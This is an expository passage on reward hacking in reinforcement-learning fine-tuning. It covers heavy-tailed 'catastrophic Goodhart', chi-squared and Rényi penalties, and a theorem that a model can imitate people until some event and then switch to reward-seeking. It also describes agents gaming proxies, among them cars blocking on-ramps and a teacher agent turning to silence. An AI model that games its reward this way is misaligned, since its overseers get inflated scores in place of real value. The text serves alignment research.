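*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward *U* of an output as its true value *V* plus an error *X*. The results depend on how often very large errors occur. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding *x* falls more slowly than every decaying exponential as *x* grows. Financial returns are a standard example. The normal distribution has a light tail.

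If the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, then for any average reward and any KL above zero, some model reaches that reward within that KL. It can be built as follows:

1. Choose a high threshold *t*. Let *q* be the reference model's probability of producing an output that scores above it.
2. Raise this probability to *p*, which is much larger than *q* but still small.
3. Lower the probability of every other output by the same factor.

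The KL divergence from the reference model is then

$$\mathrm{KL} = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The average reward rises by roughly *p* × *t* or more, while the KL is at most about *p* × ln(1/*q*). If the reward has a heavy tail, ln(1/*q*) grows more slowly than *t*, so a high enough threshold *t* gives a large gain in average reward with a tiny KL.

Suppose that the reference model's outputs score above *x* with probability 1/*x*³, for any *x* of at least 1. Their average reward is then 1.5. Kwa and colleagues illustrate the construction on a distribution with a similar tail by setting *p* = 1/*t*^0.8, which gives these results here:

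| Threshold *t* | Reference probability *q* | New probability *p* | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 | 5.2 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.0001 | 16.5 | 0.0024 |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 151.5 | 0.0000005 |

The last model behaves like the reference model except that it produces a very high-scoring output once in a hundred million attempts, yet its average reward is about a hundred times as high. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 0.0024 could raise the average by at most 0.07.

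The same limit applies to the true value, *V*, if its tail is light. The average of *V* can then hardly change when the KL is tiny, so almost all of the extra reward must come from the error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward is arbitrarily high but the true value is no better than before training.

Increasing the penalty weight β does not help when the reward is heavy-tailed. The formula for the tilted distribution requires *Z*, the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference model, to be finite, but with such a reward *Z* is infinite for every β. The combined objective then has no upper limit, and no distribution maximizes it. The construction also works for language models. Because the reward depends only on the finished text, one can reweight whole texts by their scores and then compute the next-token probabilities that produce the new distribution.

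If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the penalised objective still favours valuable outputs as strongly as it would with a perfect reward. The weight exp(*U*/β) splits into exp(*V*/β) × exp(*X*/β), and because *X* is independent of *V*, the second factor does not change the distribution of *V*. As β falls, the average true value rises without limit, provided that *V* has no upper limit.

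Tails also matter in methods that don't use KL. Kwa and colleagues analyse a procedure that keeps only outputs with proxy rewards above a threshold, and then raises the threshold. The proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and an error. If the two are independent and the error has the heavier tail, extremely high proxy rewards are usually due to the error, and the selected outputs end up no better than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless (as in catastrophic Goodhart), from a strong form, in which it does harm.

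### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

To find out, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with seven billion. Both scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts generated by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but a chatbot almost never writes such strings.

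Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the team also searched for high-scoring strings using an existing technique for attacking chatbots. The best string it found scored only modestly above average and was extremely unlikely under Llama, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A model that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.4 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same KL, a model could instead answer only with the top-scoring one in 600,000 of Llama's responses.

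These tests measured rewards, not errors, although a light-tailed reward makes a heavy-tailed error unlikely. The search also covered only a small part of the possible strings. No reward for texts of limited length can strictly have a heavy tail, because a finite set of texts has a highest score. In practice, it matters whether the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

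The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find one of the bad models. Kwa and colleagues think this is more likely when engineers hold the KL at a fixed value. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, the model can lower the quality of its ordinary answers with very little loss of reward, which leaves more of the fixed KL for more extreme exploits.

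Engineers can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward. Researchers who train models on Atari games, for example, often limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But a cap can misstate the objective. A stock-trading agent trained on capped profits has no incentive to distinguish huge gains and losses from those at the cap, even though the huge ones may matter more than everything else it does.

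Capping the reward does not prevent ordinary reward hacking either. In the earlier medical example, no answer could score more than 2, yet the average true value still fell to 0.08 when β was too small. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies programs that choose among sampled answers using rewards with a maximum of 1. Its analysis suggests that the risk of hacking still depends on how densely the scores of the reference model's answers cluster near that maximum, which varies from prompt to prompt.

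### Light-tailed errors that depend on the true value

The reassuring result about light tails assumes that the error is independent of the true value, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption probably fails in practice. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every true value. The true value is normally distributed with a variance of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs whose true value is below −1 or above 1, but has a normally distributed error with a variance of 4 for outputs in between.

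A proxy score above 6 is then about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre output with a lucky error than from an excellent one. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs levels off at 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but the higher values within the mediocre range need less luck, so they come to dominate.)

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what dependence does when the value and the error are jointly normal. Let *a* be the variance of the true value, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. If someone keeps only outputs that score above a high threshold *m*, the average true value is approximately

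$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m.$$

The proof assumes that true values vary more than the errors, which makes the fraction positive, so true value keeps rising. The same expression gives the average true value of outputs that score exactly *m*, whichever varies more. The fraction is negative if the error varies more than the true value and tends strongly in the opposite direction. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, true value falls by 0.25 on average for each additional point of proxy reward, even though both tails are light.

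This may partly explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though open reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that highly rewarded answers contain features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. But the normal model produces a straight line, so something else must explain why true reward rises before it falls.

Dependence between the error and the true value can also turn the weak form of Goodhart's law into the strong one. In another example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true value is never negative and averages 1, while the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the true value is smallest. In one version, outputs with proxy scores above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001, so selecting for high scores mostly selects nearly worthless outputs.

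### Penalising large changes in probability

The models in the table keep a low KL because the formula takes the logarithm of each change in probability. An output that becomes a billion times as likely contributes only 20.7 times its new probability. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence leaves out the logarithm:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} - 1$$

For the three models in the table, this divergence is about 630, 10⁷ and 10¹⁴ respectively, so it rises as the KL approaches zero. *Correlated Proxies* proves that a penalty based on this divergence can give a guarantee about true reward, which nobody can observe during training.

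The guarantee assumes a reasonable proxy, defined as one that has a positive correlation, *r*, with the true reward across the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. The proxy may be wildly wrong about anything the base policy never does. In the earlier traffic example, average speed is the proxy for short commutes, and the base policy is typical human driving. The optimised cars raised average speed by blocking the on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway flowed freely while the cars stuck behind the blockage waited indefinitely. The correlation disappeared because human drivers almost never block on-ramps.

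If we measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward, the theorem is

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Subtract *r* times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, and its variance is 1 − *r*².
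2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a quantity's average can differ between two policies by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times √χ². The remainder can therefore rise by at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²).
3. The rise in the remainder equals the proxy gain minus *r* times the true gain. Rearranging gives the theorem.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training has moved the policy to a χ² of 1. A proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 ≈ 0.38. A proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain, since the formula gives −0.125. By the same inequality, the proxy gain cannot exceed √χ², which is 1 here, so it must be more than 60% of its maximum to guarantee a true gain. With a correlation of 0.3, it must be more than 95%.

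In some problems, no policy can make the guaranteed gain positive, even though a policy could improve both rewards. *Correlated Proxies* constructs such cases for every correlation between 0 and 1. In these cases, the penalty prevents reward hacking by keeping the policy where it started. The theorem also applies only to policies limited to behaviour the base policy sometimes produces, so it guarantees nothing about entirely new behaviour.

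### Comparing situations as well as actions

The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each situation. The χ² in the theorem compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. A small change in actions can make a large difference to the χ².

Suppose the base policy has a 1% chance at each step of permanently leaving a good situation, so it stays for 100 steps on average. Doubling the chance to 2% halves the average stay, but the KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.004 per step. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward included the cost of insulin, and a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the base policy let patients' glucose drift far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone, whatever its formula, can guarantee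 an improvement in true reward.

There are too many possible situations to calculate directly how often a policy reaches each one, so the team trained a second network to distinguish situations reached by the new policy from those reached by the base policy. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies, and the training program uses this estimate to adjust the reward.

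The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. For each penalty, the team chose the strength that worked best. Higher (less negative) values are better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
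| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ², situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policy did worse than the base policy in every task. The ordinary KL penalty prevented this in almost every task, but it produced essentially no improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Most of the gain in the glucose task came from including situations in the penalty, and changing from KL to χ² added little. The change to χ² mattered more in the tomato task. The team chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which designers would not have, although χ² penalties worked across a wider range of strengths than KL penalties.

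The distinction disappears for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time. The prompt is the situation and the policy cannot influence it, so comparing actions is enough. In the team's language-model test, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the base model scored 16.37 and unpenalised training reduced this to 9.16. Training with the KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and with the χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is well within the variation between KL runs. The distinction returns when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation, because its actions then change what it sees next.

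Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, tested a related family of penalties on language models. The Rényi divergence of order α is

$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_x P(x)^{\alpha}\,Q(x)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2. If this divergence is limited at α = 2, the best model normally weights each output's reference probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a cut-off, and never produces outputs below the cut-off. An answer 10 points above the cut-off gets ten times the weight of an answer one point above it, compared with about 8,100 times in the tilted distribution at β = 1.

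Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed, so they created heavy tails artificially. They raised the size of each training score to a power, such as 8, and kept its sign. This turns 2 into 256 and 0.5 into 0.004 without changing which answer ranks higher. They then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured its quality with a separate, stronger reward model. With the altered rewards, quality rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

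All the runs used a penalty weight of 1. The Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so the higher orders also penalised any given change more heavily. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the penalty's form and how much from its strength. The paper's guarantee also doesn't cover tails as heavy as the 1/*x*³ in the earlier example. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument does, because that reward has a standard deviation of 0.87. With a χ² limit of 1, the average reward could therefore rise by at most 0.87.

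### When the reference model only imitates people

All these measures compare the new model with the reference model, but people usually care whether the new model behaves like the humans whose data trained the reference. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that closeness to an imitator does not guarantee closeness to the humans it imitates.

Suppose trusted people never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The forward KL from the people to the imitator, which likelihood training minimises, is only −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01. If the new model copies the imitator exactly, its penalty is zero, but its reverse KL to the people is infinite because it sometimes takes the action they never take. Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions that are both close to a third may be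 far from each other.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an imitator that reasons perfectly with unlimited computing power. It uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the behaviour seen so far, gives each program a prior probability that halves with every additional bit of length, and updates by Bayes' rule.

Suppose an event occurs for the first time. For every program that imitates the people, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until this event and then maximizes reward. Both programs fit the past equally well, so if the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must give the reward-seeking programs a combined probability of at least about one in a million. A new model can then switch to pursuing reward after the event while keeping its total KL divergence from the imitator to at most 20 bits, or about 14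 nats.

In general, the cost in bits is less than

$$d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi),$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that specifies something. *U* is the reward function, *E* is the new event, *v* is the reward to be reached, ξ is the imitator's probability for the history so far, and *d* is a small constant. Many rewards and events have short descriptions. The model can also imitate people until a suitable event arrives, spending almost none of its KL allowance in the meantime.

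More data help only by reducing the number of simple events the imitator has not yet seen. Once an event has occurred in the data, the imitator has learned how people respond to it. Cohen and colleagues prove, however, that as the data grow, the complexity of the simplest new event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets. But the proof relies on events such as the arrival of a particular time step. A very distant step can have a short description, as 10¹⁰⁰ does, so the result does not show that a simple new event will happen soon.

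Using a different divergence could be worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability moves from some actions to others. If training limits this distance, it raises the probability only of the actions with the highest reward, even if the reference exactly copies the trusted people. Moving 1% of the probability to an action adds the same distance whether people take that action often or never. A KL limit at least rules out actions to which the reference gives zero probability.

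### The silent teacher

To look for a similar effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the agent's reference model. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Instead of a fixed penalty weight, the agent had a KL allowance of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation (nats are the units of KL when it is calculated with natural logarithms).

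With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral reward of 0.5. The first few silences added a lot of divergence because the reference model gave them low probability. After that, the reference model predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and therefore more reward. With a limit of 10 nats, it could not force complete silence, but it still used most of the 10 nats to move toward it.

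Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared the teachers in pairs. It rated the reference model's teacher above the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and above the 20-nat agent in 89%. It rated the 10-nat agent above the 20-nat agent in 82%.

If a model always shows a behaviour and its KL divergence from the reference model is 10 nats, the behaviour must have a probability of at least about one in 22,000 under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that, in so many of the training conversations, a teacher repeatedly responds with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the data than from the reference model that imitates them, though nobody can measure the distance to those people directly.

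When the team doubled the length of the conversation but kept the same total KL allowance, silence did not become rarer, and in the 20-nat runs it took up a larger share of the teacher's turns. The team recommends measuring total KL because the average per token would have made the longer conversations look closer to the reference model.

The experiment supports the idea that a model can diverge from the base model once to enter a simple pattern and then follow it with little further divergence, but it does not confirm the entire theory. The theorem relies on reward-seeking being simple, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral is also not a perfect Bayesian reasoner, and a neural network might give the dangerous programs much more or much less probability than Solomonoff induction would. The theorem also does not show that training would find a reward-seeking policy. A divergence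 limit below the number of bits that policy requires might prevent it, but nobody knows that number for a real model.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator so that it gives an action no more probability than the trusted people might. At each step it keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of their behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these explanations assigns to it. Suppose one explanation gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator uses 0.6 and 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it asks a person what to do.

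If the true explanation is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any new model's KL to the imitator is then at least as large as its KL to the people, because lowering the reference probabilities never reduces the divergence. A limit on the KL to the imitator therefore also limits the KL to the people. A larger set is more likely to contain the true explanation, and engineers can make this as close to certain as they like if they accept more requests for help.

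Those requests become rarer with experience. In theory, the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all steps, is finite. But no practical algorithm exists. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might leave out the same possibility. They also accept that restricting a system to what people might do limits how far it can surpass them.

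### What a safe anchor would need

None of these remedies covers every failure. Capping the reward blocks the construction by Kwa and colleagues, but it doesn't address the theorem and experiment by Cohen and colleagues, where rewards already lie between 0 and 1. A cautious imitator avoids actions that trusted people would never take, but there are a great many strings that those people have a tiny probability of writing. If one of these strings receives an enormous reward, a KL penalty would be inadequate even if it kept the model close to a perfect copy of those people.

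Both kinds of exploit incur a larger penalty under χ² than under KL. Always showing a behaviour that has a probability of one in 22,000 under the reference gives a KL of 10 nats but a χ² of about 22,000. A χ² penalty doesn't discourage the imitator's own mistakes, because a model that copies the imitator has zero χ² as well as zero KL.

The requirement in *Correlated Proxies* is easier to check than the trustworthiness of an imitator. Engineers can sample outputs from the base policy, ask people to rate them and calculate the correlation with the proxy. But the sample can miss rare errors. Suppose true rewards have a variance of 1 and the proxy equals the true reward except on one output in a million, which it scores 1,000 points too high. The real correlation is about 0.71. A sample of 10,000 outputs has a 99% chance of containing no such error. The engineers would then measure a perfect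 correlation and, if they followed the theorem, apply no penalty.
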